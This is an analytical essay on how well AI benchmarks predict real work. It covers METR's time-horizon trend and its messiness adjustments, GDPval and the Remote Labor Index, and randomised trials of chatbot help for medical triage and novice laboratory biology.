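Messier tasks also tend to be longer, so a simple comparison of success rates would mix the two effects. To separate them, Kwa and colleagues first predicted the success rate on each task from its length. They then fitted a straight line to what was left over:

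$$\text{observed success} - \text{success predicted from length} = a - 0.081 \times \text{messiness}$$

Here $a$ is a constant. Among tasks of the same length, each extra messiness feature is associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower. If $\beta$ is 1 and an agent has a 50% chance of completing a task, making the task about 40% longer would produce the same drop, to 42%. Messiness accounts for about a quarter of the variation that remains after allowing for length ($R^2$ = 0.251).

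Going from the average task to a research paper would add between 6 and 12 messiness features. If the linear trend continued that far, success would fall by between 47 and 96 percentage points, enough to reduce a 50% success rate to almost zero. The trend can't stay linear indefinitely, because success rates can't fall below zero. A forecaster who applies METR's time horizon to research is therefore relying on a range of messiness where there are no tasks to test the trend.

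The score may also exaggerate the effect. Kwa and colleagues chose features they expected the models of the time to struggle with, and they warn that corrections based on the score may work less well for much older or newer models. In one experiment, making a task messier improved the performance of OpenAI's o1 model. The task was to find a fact in a collection of files, and the question referred to "the AR report". The researchers removed this clue and gave the files meaningless names. People then took 53 minutes on average instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for "AR report", found nothing because the document was called the "ARA report", and guessed. Without the clue, it searched more widely.

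### Why a similar trend is only weak support

Kwa and colleagues found that agents improved about as fast on messy tasks as on clean ones, and saw no sign that progress on the messier tasks was levelling off. On tasks shorter than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier half and the cleaner half.

This is some reason to trust the trend, because the messier half should have fallen behind if features such as limited resources or irreversible mistakes had been holding agents back more and more. But a program scored the tasks in both halves, so the comparison can't reveal a growing error that both share. The same is true of the similar trends across benchmarks. Training could cause such an error, because AI companies use reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, and this may improve performance on checkable work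 faster than on other work.

One of the paper's main authors writes in a later METR post that anyone can turn an automatically graded task into a training task. A benchmark that did not overestimate real-world performance at all would therefore need more realistic tasks than AI companies use in training, which he considers hard to achieve.

The messier half is also not very messy, since even its messiest tasks have only half the features on the list. Equal percentage-point gains in success need not mean equal growth in horizons. When $\beta$ is 1, raising success on a task from 10% to 50% takes a ninefold increase in the horizon, while going from 40% to 80% takes a sixfold increase. The better test is to have people judge the work of successive models. METR's maintainers did this for five models and found weak evidence that the gap between test results and human review was growing.

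### Five issues from METR's own code

Kwa and colleagues also ran a small test on real work. They took five recent issues from one of METR's private projects and split one in two because it described two separate jobs. They did not limit the selection to issues that a program could grade, so the project's maintainers scored each solution as they would a pull request. A solution got 0 if it needed a fundamental rewrite, 0.25 if it needed changes before merging, 0.75 if it could be merged despite small flaws, and 1 if it could be merged as it was.

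Three AI models attempted the issues, usually five times each. Contractors from the group that METR uses to time its tasks attempted four of the issues. The last three columns give the models' average scores.

| Issue | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
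| 9, first part | 235 minutes | Not tried | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9, second part | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 0 | 1 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 20 minutes | Not tried | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. One contractor spent nearly two hours on issue 8 but scored only 0.25. The contractors often did not know the project's tools or statistical methods. The AI models had this knowledge but struggled with the wider context of the code.

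Issue 11 was the simplest for the maintainers. It asked for short comments in ten Python files, and they finished it in less than five minutes. The AI models did not complete it once in 30 runs. (The paper's table lists 31 runs, and one of GPT-4o's appears to have earned partial credit.)

These failures are surprising only if we measure the task by the maintainers' time. METR put o1's horizon at 39 minutes. If $\beta$ is 1, the formula gives o1 an 89% chance on a five-minute task but only about a 30% chance on a 93-minute one. o1 failed all eight of its attempts, which would be very unlikely at 89% but only unlucky at 30%. The models' results on the other issues also fitted the contractors' times reasonably well, though the fit is loose with so few issues.

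A horizon is thus closer to what a capable newcomer could do in that time than to what an employee could. If the ratios of 5 and 18 applied to Opus 4.6, its 12 hours would correspond to between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours of a maintainer's work. Those estimates are probably too low for long tasks, because a newcomer has to learn the project only once. On the easiest problems in SWE-bench Verified, METR's contractors took about eight times as long as the estimates for an engineer who had spent a few hours with the code. On two longer problems, they took only about 10% longer than estimated.

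The test also found that maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to score each attempt. If a job takes the maintainer five minutes, checking takes 3.5 minutes and writing prompts takes no time, an agent would save time only if it succeeded on more than 70% of attempts. Easier issues were usually quicker to check, so the true threshold for such jobs may be lower.

### Should the messier half have been the headline?

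METR publicised the time horizon for all its tasks together and kept the messiness results for the body of the paper and its appendices. Witkin objects to this in *Against the METR graph*. No model in the original analysis succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. METR accepts that messier tasks are closer to real work, so Witkin thinks this result should have been the headline. He suspects the paper would then have had much less influence.

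Witkin is right that the headline figure describes unusually clean work, and many people who shared the graph left that out. But messier tasks also tend to be longer, so the 30% score partly reflects their length, which the time horizon already takes into account. A separate time horizon for messy tasks would have been a fairer headline. The regression suggests that it would have been shorter, but the suite has few short, messy tasks from which to calculate it.

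Witkin also criticizes how METR measured the human times. METR found many of its contractors through its employees' professional networks, had only about three successful attempts per task, and paid by the hour, with bonuses for speed that most people could not expect to win. He adds that many of the tasks or their solutions were public, so models might have learned them in training. When METR later tested this by leaving out the tasks with public solutions, most models' horizons changed by only 5% to 10%. Opus 4.6 was the exception, mainly because of a handful of machine-learning tasks, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks.

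METR's main answer to criticism of its time horizon estimates is that the growth rate matters more than the level. The later METR post says the important results were the doubling time and the date when the trend reaches a one-month horizon, rather than the horizon of any particular model. Its author does not know whether Opus 4.5's true horizon is 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours.

### How much an error in the level matters

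The paper's own figures make it possible to test this answer. If the horizon is now $h$ and doubles every $D$ years, the time until it reaches $H$ is

$$D \log_2 \frac{H}{h}$$

Starting from o1's 39 minutes, the time horizon has to double eight times to reach a working month (167 hours). With a doubling time of 218 days (about 0.6 years), that takes 4.8 years. If o1's true horizon were half as long, it would take one more doubling, which adds 0.6 years. If the doubling time were twice as long, the eight doublings would take another 4.8 years.

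So METR is right about errors of this size. But an error in the level can be much larger than a factor of two:

| Error | Delay in reaching one month |
|---|---|
| True horizon is 2 times shorter | 0.6 years |
| True horizon is 10 times shorter | 2.0 years |
| True horizon is 18 times shorter | 2.5 years |
| True horizon is 100 times shorter | 4.0 years |
| True doubling time is 2 times longer | 4.8 years |

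Two and a half years is a long time for anyone who has to prepare for such systems. The current level of performance also matters more than the rate of improvement to a company deciding what it can hand over to an agent this month.

The answer works only if METR has the slope right, which the evidence mostly supports. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid METR's calculations, allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although a systematic error in the times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, so METR's decision to leave them out makes the models look less capable. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned better people to the harder tasks, which might affect the slope.

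The choice of tasks and dates makes a bigger difference. METR's doubling time is about 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Switching to the new task suite alone shortened the figure since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Eight doublings take 4.3 years at the slowest rate and just under two years at the fastest.

The slope of the trend can also depend on whose completion times METR uses. Witkin argues that experts would save more time on long tasks than on very short ones, so the true trend would be flatter. The SWE-bench Verified results suggest the opposite, at least for tasks longer than a few minutes, because familiarity with the code saved the most time on the easiest problems. When Kwa and colleagues used the estimates for engineers who knew the code, horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for models from 2024 on METR's own tasks. Kwa and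 colleagues suspect the estimates for easy problems were too low, which made the weaker models look worse than they were and the trend too steep.

Equal multiples of human time may not be equal increases in difficulty for AI either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The models released between GPT-4 and late 2024 progressed through most of that easier range, so the trend probably overstates how much they improved. By the same reasoning, it understates the improvement of later models, which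 have kept up the pace on harder tasks.

### Other kinds of work

METR's headline time horizon applies mainly to software, machine learning and cybersecurity. When METR used the same method in other areas, it found similar horizons for mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which an agent operates a computer by looking at the screen, partly because of poor perception. A software horizon could therefore have overstated performance on office work of that kind by more than the messiness results alone would suggest, though the trends in different areas were similar.

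Chess shows that the error can be very large. Epoch AI describes an analysis by Tamay Besiroglu in which a time horizon measured on chess would have reached hours or days by the early 1990s, when computers could do very little other intellectual work. Human effort also doesn't always predict how difficult a task is for AI. In SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the price of a job had no correlation with a model's success, and according to the METR post, the reason is still unclear.

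The strongest recent challenge to METR's trend comes from records of work inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares OpenAI's and Google's data on their own staff's use of AI with the horizons that METR's trend would imply for the same models. At 80% success, the implied horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend would suggest. If this is correct, METR's trend overstates how fast horizons grow as well as how long they are, and METR's main answer to its critics fails.

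These ratios are uncertain, partly because METR had not measured the models. Naam estimated their horizons from an index of benchmark scores, well beyond the range in which METR trusts its own suite. Some of the companies' tasks may also have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses. An 80% horizon is very sensitive to this. If one task in ten is impossible, an agent has to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, which halves its horizon when $\beta$ is 1. If one in five is impossible, no agent can reliably reach 80% at any length. Four months is also a short period for judging a trend. Still, a gap of more than thirtyfold is large, and it is in the direction one would expect from the messiness results.

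METR's November 2026 update partly fills a gap in the original analysis by including some tasks whose results people must judge. In one, models designed new tests of AI, which METR's researchers scored. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Both results are evidence that models perform worse where success is hard to check. To learn how fast models are improving on such tasks, METR will have to give the same tasks to later models.

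## Paid professional work: GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both test AI on paid professional work. GDPval covers tasks from office jobs, while the Remote Labor Index uses whole freelance projects such as animated advertisements and apartment designs. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 39% on GDPval and 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index. People graded both, so automatic grading can't explain the difference.

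### How OpenAI built GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, it includes the mainly computer-based occupations that earn the most in total wages. People with at least four years' experience in an occupation, and 14 on average, wrote tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, usually some files to work from, and an expert's finished result. At least three other people reviewed each task.

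The full set has 1,320 tasks. OpenAI published 220 of them and used the same 220 for its main results. Half of these take an expert five hours or more, and the longest takes 100 hours.

To grade a task, an expert in the same occupation looked at the request and the files, then ranked two or more unlabelled results. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The experts could sometimes guess which results came from AI, because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name and OpenAI's models often used long dashes.

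### Complete instructions and one attempt

One task on the page for Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* is to draw a stage plan for a touring band. The request lists what each of the five musicians plays and needs to hear. It also specifies that the drummer's loudspeaker goes at about 10 o'clock, that the front of the stage goes at the bottom of the page, how to number the outputs, and which microphones to leave out. A sound technician would normally learn much of this by talking to the band, but an AI model gets it all at the start and submits its plan without feedback.

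GDPval therefore uses longer tasks and a different grading method from the usual benchmark, but its tasks are still fully specified and self-contained. OpenAI left out tasks that need a lot of unwritten knowledge, proprietary software or communication with other people. The experts who graded the work rated 89% of the requests as about as clear as they would expect in real life. This suggests the individual requests are realistic, but someone in the job often has to work out what to ask for before making a request.

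In another test, OpenAI shortened the requests to an average of 42% of their original length by leaving out details such as where to find data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse against the experts, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

This is fairly direct evidence that complete instructions raise scores, since the same model did the same kind of work with and without them. But OpenAI tested only one model, now more than a year old, and did not measure how much worse an expert would do with the shorter requests. Some of the missing details were also about formatting, which a person could have settled by asking a quick question.

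### What GDPval's scores mean

The best model at launch was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Experts rated 47.6% of its results as good as or better than the human expert's. GPT-5 had a win rate of 39.0%, and the older GPT-4o had 12.5%. These models are from 2025, and current models are much stronger. In October 2026, the news site EconoTimes noted that OpenAI had not published a GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra.

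Work that loses a comparison on GDPval can still be usable. OpenAI asked other experts to rate the results on which GPT-5 had lost. They considered about 29% of them unfit for use, including about 3% that could have been catastrophic. In another 23% of ratings, they preferred GPT-5's version to the original expert's. Most of the rest were acceptable but weaker than the original expert's. If GPT-5 lost 61% of comparisons and 29% of those losses were unfit for use, about 18% of all its results were unusable, assuming that the results that didn't lose were good enough.

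The time saved was much smaller than these figures might suggest, because someone has to check the work. Patwardhan and colleagues put the average task at 404 minutes for an expert and the average review at 109 minutes. GPT-5 itself needed about 4.5 minutes. If the expert redoes every task that GPT-5 loses, the expected time is

$$4.5 + 109 + (1 - 0.39) \times 404 \approx 360 \text{ minutes}$$

GPT-5 worked 90 times as fast as the expert, but using it in this way would save only 11% of the expert's time. Using GPT-4o would have taken the expert longer than working without it, because its work was so rarely good enough to use. The calculation understates the time saved, because an expert could often repair a weak result instead of starting again. But it also leaves out the harm from any serious mistake that the reviewer misses.

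GDPval can also understate what models can do. GPT-5's win rate rose by about 5 percentage points with a longer prompt that told it to check its files for errors, a slightly better scaffold, and a step that picked the best of four attempts. Before these changes, more than half of the PDFs it produced contained stray black squares.

### When an AI model replaces the expert

Expert grading is expensive, so OpenAI also built an automatic grader based on GPT-5. It agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Flipping a coin would give 50% agreement by the same measure, so the experts' agreement with each other was 21 points above chance, and the grader's agreement with them was 16 points above chance, about a quarter less.

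The grader's judgments matched those of human graders least often for OpenAI's own strongest models, which fits earlier evidence that AI models tend to favour their own answers. OpenAI excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader could not judge them reliably. The grader has no internet access, for example, and has trouble with sounds other than speech. OpenAI still recommends using human experts to grade the work.

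Artificial Analysis runs its own version, GDPval-AA, in which agents can use a command line and browse the web. GDPval-AA originally used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to compare pairs of results, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. The comparisons produce an Elo rating, a scale borrowed from chess on which a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning a comparison.

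In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led version 2.1 with 1866 points, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. The margins of error are about 26 points, so any of the three could be the best. The scale sets DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600, and Opus 5.5's 266-point lead over it implies that Opus 5.5's work would beat DeepSeek's about 82% of the time. But Opus 5.5 could have the same lead whether its work was as good as an expert's on 50% of tasks or on 95%, so the rating can't replace the original comparison with people.

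The ratings aren't comparable between versions either. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 1861 on version 2. The same model scored 1730 on version 2.1 because the scale changed.

### Whole freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company, built the Remote Labor Index from 240 projects, most of which had been paid jobs on the freelance platform Upwork. They recruited 358 freelancers and bought samples of their past work, each with the client's brief, the files the client had supplied and the finished result (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Remote Labor Index*). The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages were higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because a few projects were very large.

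In one project, a client wants an apartment redesigned. The agent gets a scanned floor plan, photos and some measurements. It has to produce three bathroom designs with 3D models and realistic images, six furniture layouts, and detailed plans for the lighting, electrical equipment and floor finishes of the chosen layout. It must also redraw the original plan in a format that architects' software can edit. The original is in metric units, but some of the drawings have to use feet and inches.

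The evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. To pass, the agent's work has to satisfy the brief as well as the freelancer's does. Evaluators are told to forgive small flaws if the freelancer's work has similar ones. Three people evaluate each result, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

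These projects are still well specified and self-contained. Mazeika and colleagues made sure that each brief and its files contained everything needed, and they instructed the agents not to ask questions. They also excluded work that requires talking to clients or working in a team. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for Epoch AI, gives this as the main reason why even high scores on GDPval or the Remote Labor Index would not mean that AI could do a whole job.

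### From 2.5% to 15.8%

When the Remote Labor Index launched in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, passed six of the 240 projects (2.5%). Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed five each, GPT-5 passed four and Gemini 2.5 Pro passed two.

Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index by July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. With 240 projects, the margin of error for Fable 5 is about 5 percentage points. Anthropic has since released stronger models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, so the best models could probably score above 15.8% by the end of 2026.

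Some reports, such as Import AI (2026), give Fable 5's score as 16.1%. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, explains that this earlier figure was based on 218 projects because US export controls had interrupted the test. Fable 5 would have scored 14.6% even if it had failed all 22 missing projects.

The rise since launch reflects more generous test conditions as well as better models. In 2025, the agents spent an average of $2.34 per project, and those in one of the main scaffolds had an hour to work by default. In July 2026, they had up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics processor when they needed one, and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. They also had more than 30 professional programs and a second AI agent that criticised each result so that the first could improve it. Nobody has run the 2025 models under the 2026 conditions, so it is unclear how much of the rise comes from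 the change in conditions.

### Why the work failed

For the 2025 models, Mazeika and colleagues sorted the evaluators' comments on about 400 results into four kinds of problem. A result could have more than one.

| Problem | Share of AI results | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Childlike drawings made of simple shapes |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% | A video of 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes |
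| Corrupted or unusable files | 17.6% | Empty files |
| Inconsistencies | 14.8% | A house that looks different in each picture |

Few of these failures seem to come from a vague brief. An agent that submits an eight-second video either failed to make the rest or didn't notice it was missing. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many failures to the agents' inability to check their own work, especially when checking meant looking at a drawing or playing a game. The agents did better on audio editing, image generation, report writing and code for interactive charts.

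The 2026 models made subtler mistakes. Fable 5's redesign of an engagement ring looked much better than earlier models' versions, but the prongs holding the stone were too crude for professional work. In the apartment project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of the bathroom made with an image generator. Its actual 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures.

### The same projects graded by people and by AI

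The Center for AI Safety also built an AI judge that opens the files and decides whether a client would accept the work. It adjusted the judge's pass mark until the judge's results matched the human results for four earlier models, which had passed 3.3% of projects overall. Then it tried the judge on two newer models.

| Model | Passed by people | Passed by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models together | 3.3% | About 3% |
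| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The work was the same in both columns, so this comparison isolates the effect of automatic grading. For each of the newer models, people rejected more than half of the work that the judge passed, even assuming that the judge passed everything people accepted. That is a higher proportion than METR found when maintainers reviewed code that had passed its tests.

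The error also grew as the models improved. Between the earlier models and Opus 4.8, the human score rose about two and a half times, but the judge's score rose about sixfold. Anyone who relied on the judge would have overestimated both how good the models were and how fast they were improving. This is probably because newer models produce work that looks right at first sight, and finding the faults takes skill with professional software that AI judges also lack. For example, a judge that looks only at GPT-5.5's bathroom picture will miss the broken 3D model behind it.

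The judge still ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did. So a ranking such as GDPval-AA may be a reasonable guide to which model is better, even though an AI judge can be badly wrong about how many results a client would accept.

### Why GPT-5 scored 39% and 1.7%

Both tests compared GPT-5's work with a professional's, and people judged both, yet its scores were 37 points apart. The tests differ in several other ways:

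| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Median human time | 5 hours | 11.5 hours |
| Typical files | Documents, spreadsheets and slides, with some audio, video and design files | 3D models, technical drawings, video, audio and games |
| Software needed | Mostly office programs and code | Often specialised design or media programs |
| Instructions | Complete | Complete |
| Do judges know which work is AI's? | Not officially | Yes |
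| Pass mark | At least as good as an expert's work | As good as a freelancer's work, and acceptable to a client |

Project size is a less likely explanation than it seems. On GDPval, models did best on tasks of up to two hours and steadily worse on longer ones. But in the July 2026 results for the Remote Labor Index, success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. If length were the main problem, agents should have done much better on the short projects. These results also conflict with the assumption behind time horizons that tasks are harder for AI when they take people longer.

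The pass mark might matter more. A model can win a comparison on GDPval when both results are poor, whereas the freelancer's work in the Remote Labor Index has to be good enough for a client. Evaluators may also be harsher when they know they are looking at AI work. The Remote Labor Index's evaluators agreed with each other 94% of the time, but nearly every project failed, and two people who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree 95% of the time.

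Two members of the research team regraded 50 randomly chosen results to check whether the evaluators had been too strict, and found no wrongly rejected work. With a sample this small, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%. Even if evaluators had wrongly rejected 6% of GPT-5's work, its score would have been under 8%, far below 39%. The check is not fully independent, because the researchers also wrote the evaluators' instructions.

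The most likely explanation is the type of work. Many GDPval tasks involve writing and analysing documents, which suits language models, while most Remote Labor Index tasks require an agent to make and inspect visual or audio files. The failures in 2025 fit this explanation, as do METR's much shorter time horizons for tasks that require reading a screen. GPT-5 also ran in a different scaffold in each test, which may account for some of the gap. Neither team varied these features separately, so nobody can say how many of the 37 points each one explains.

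If the type of work is the main cause, much of the gap does not come from the benchmarks' shared format. A short, automatically graded test of technical drawing might also have given GPT-5 a low score. The error would then come from the choice of subjects, because a benchmark can measure work on documents and code accurately and still mislead anyone who applies its score to design work.

The choice of subjects also makes AI look worse on the Remote Labor Index than it would across the whole freelance market. Mazeika and colleagues excluded content writing and related categories partly because AI could already do many of those projects. They also left out several kinds of programming that were hard to inspect in a web browser. If writing made up a fifth of freelance work and AI could do 80% of that writing, including it would raise Fable 5's score from 15.8% to about 29%. Adding the excluded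 projects that involve clients or teamwork might lower the score again.

### Price may be a poor guide to difficulty

AI won't necessarily be able to do the cheaper projects before the more expensive ones. OpenAI's earlier benchmark SWE-Lancer consists of more than 1,400 programming jobs from Upwork with total payments of $1 million, according to *Can AI Freelancers Compete?* (2025). It treats a higher price as a sign of a harder job, but METR has reported that price had no correlation with models' success on these jobs. Clients may pay more because a job is urgent or tedious, or because few people have the skills, and none of these necessarily makes it harder for AI.

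In the first results from the Remote Labor Index, Manus passed on 2.5% of the projects but earned only $1,720 of the possible $143,991, or 1.2%. Its share of the money was smaller than its share of the projects mainly because a few projects cost far more than the rest, including one at $22,500. Its six successes were worth an average of $287, more than the median project, so the low earnings don't show that it managed only the cheap ones.

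## When a person has to use the answer: medical advice and laboratory work

On GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, an AI model gets a complete brief and hands in finished work. People often use AI differently. Someone with a bad headache, for example, decides what to type into a chatbot, reads the reply and then chooses whether to call an ambulance. Two randomised trials outside software tested how much AI helps people who use it this way. In both, models that did well on written tests helped their users much less than their scores suggested.

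### Members of the public with a chatbot

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues, an Oxford-led team, gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of imaginary patients. (LLMs are large language models, the AI behind chatbots.) The study appeared as a preprint in April 2025 and in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. Participants had to choose the right level of care from five options, ranging from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions behind their choice.

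Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that each patient might have. A participant's answer counted as correct if it named at least one condition on the doctors' combined list.

The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups and collected 600 responses from each. Three groups used an LLM: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which can search the web. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

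| Model | Named a relevant condition, working alone | Named one in conversation with a user | Chose the right level of care, working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

When the models worked alone, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. The models alone chose the correct level of care in 56.3% of cases on average, while people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%.

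The control group, which used a search engine, did about as well as the LLM users at choosing a level of care and better at identifying relevant conditions. Its odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which implies a success rate of at most about 48%. The LLM users did worse even though the LLM could nearly always identify a relevant condition on its own.

The models, scenarios and answer key were the same with and without users, so automatic grading can't explain the gap. The scoring rule may explain some of it, because an answer needed only one match to count as correct. Users named only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that gave a longer list had more chances to be right.

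### Where information went missing

The transcripts show two separate problems. The first was that users left out facts the model needed to give good advice. Bean and colleagues read 30 randomly chosen conversations and found that in 16 of them the opening message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later. One user with the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

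In another scenario, a student suddenly gets a severe headache caused by bleeding around the brain. Two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o correctly told one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues cite this as an example of very similar messages getting opposite advice. But only the participant who got the right advice had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which is an important warning sign. An exam question would have included this detail, and a doctor could have asked the other participant about it.

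The second loss came after the models had given their advice. They suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so users were only slightly better than chance at picking out the right suggestions. One participant trusted the AI because it "seemed pretty confident".

Some of the errors came from the models. In one conversation, a model recommended calling a partial US phone number and the Australian emergency number. In two others, the model gave a correct answer first, then added wrong ones after the user supplied more details. Some users also contributed by asking narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, though others noticed a mistake and redirected the conversation.

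The averages give a rough idea of the size of each loss:

$$0.95 \times 0.72 \times 0.50 \approx 0.34$$

The first number is how often a model names a relevant condition when given the whole scenario, which is 94.9% of the time. The second is the drop to an average of 68.6% when a user describes the scenario instead. The third is the maximum share of those correct suggestions that could have reached the user's final answer.

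A medical benchmark measures only the first number, because its builders have already chosen the relevant facts and a program reads the answer, with no user to misunderstand or doubt it. Raising the first number to 1 would increase the users' success rate only from 34% to 36%. A model that asked better questions might raise the second number to 0.9, which would bring the success rate to 43% without changing the benchmark score. The three numbers aren't fully independent, since a stronger model may need fewer facts, but the example shows why a benchmark without users can miss progress as well as overstate performance.

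### Exam questions and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues checked whether tests without human users could have predicted these problems. They first tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. They then compared each model's exam score with its users' results, across ten scenarios, three models and two measures of success. The exam score was higher in 56 of the 60 comparisons. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right.

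The exam scores also did not predict well which scenarios would give users trouble. This evidence is weaker because some scenarios had very few matching questions (only six for tinnitus, for example), and random variation in such small samples would hide a real relationship.

The researchers then replaced the participants with patients simulated by GPT-4o, which was given a scenario, instructions to use everyday language and one of the three models to consult. Over 300 conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. The simulation reproduced a little over half of the drop from the models' score on their own to the human users' score.

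But the simulated patients did not vary as much as real users do. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right level of care either every time or never. Their results only weakly predicted which scenarios people would get right, and had no relationship to how well people named conditions. As with the AI judge on the Remote Labor Index, replacing people with an AI model made the results look better than they were.

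Real patients might do better or worse than the trial's participants, who were healthy and were paid £2.25 each. Someone in pain knows more about their symptoms than a page of text can convey, but may also be frightened or confused. The age of the models is a clearer limitation, since Bean and colleagues collected the data between August and October 2024. They describe the results as a lower bound on what newer models could achieve.

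People may not notice when a chatbot fails to help them. Participants who used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend LLMs for medical purposes, although their answers were no better. Similarly, the developers in METR's first trial thought AI had saved them time when it had not.

### Novices in a laboratory

In laboratory work, a person also has to carry out the advice by hand. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virologists on written troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, as one of the biology trial's leaders wrote for METR (2026). It was unclear whether a beginner could use that knowledge to make an experiment work.

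Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone on five tasks representing parts of the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks.

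The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and leading LLMs from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google without their usual safety filters. Everyone had four hours of training in using LLMs before learning which group they were in. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

Only nine people completed all three core tasks, five in the internet group and four in the LLM group. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had collected forecasts of the results from 77 people, including virologists, biosecurity experts and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. Most of the 77 had expected more people to complete all three tasks.

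| | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

### What such a small number of successes can show

The trial had only nine successes, so it can't rule out a substantial benefit from AI. The LLM group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. That interval includes the ratio of about 2.25 that the median forecaster expected. The LLM group's four successes among 77 people do rule out a success rate anywhere near the forecast 27%, but that forecast was too high partly because the tasks were harder than people thought, with or without AI.

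Hong and colleagues calculated how likely the trial was to detect effects of different sizes. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the success rate would have risen from 6.6% to about 12%, and the trial would have had only a 36% chance of finding a significant difference. If AI had tripled the odds, the chance would have been 73%. The result is therefore good evidence against a very large benefit but provides little evidence about a moderate one.

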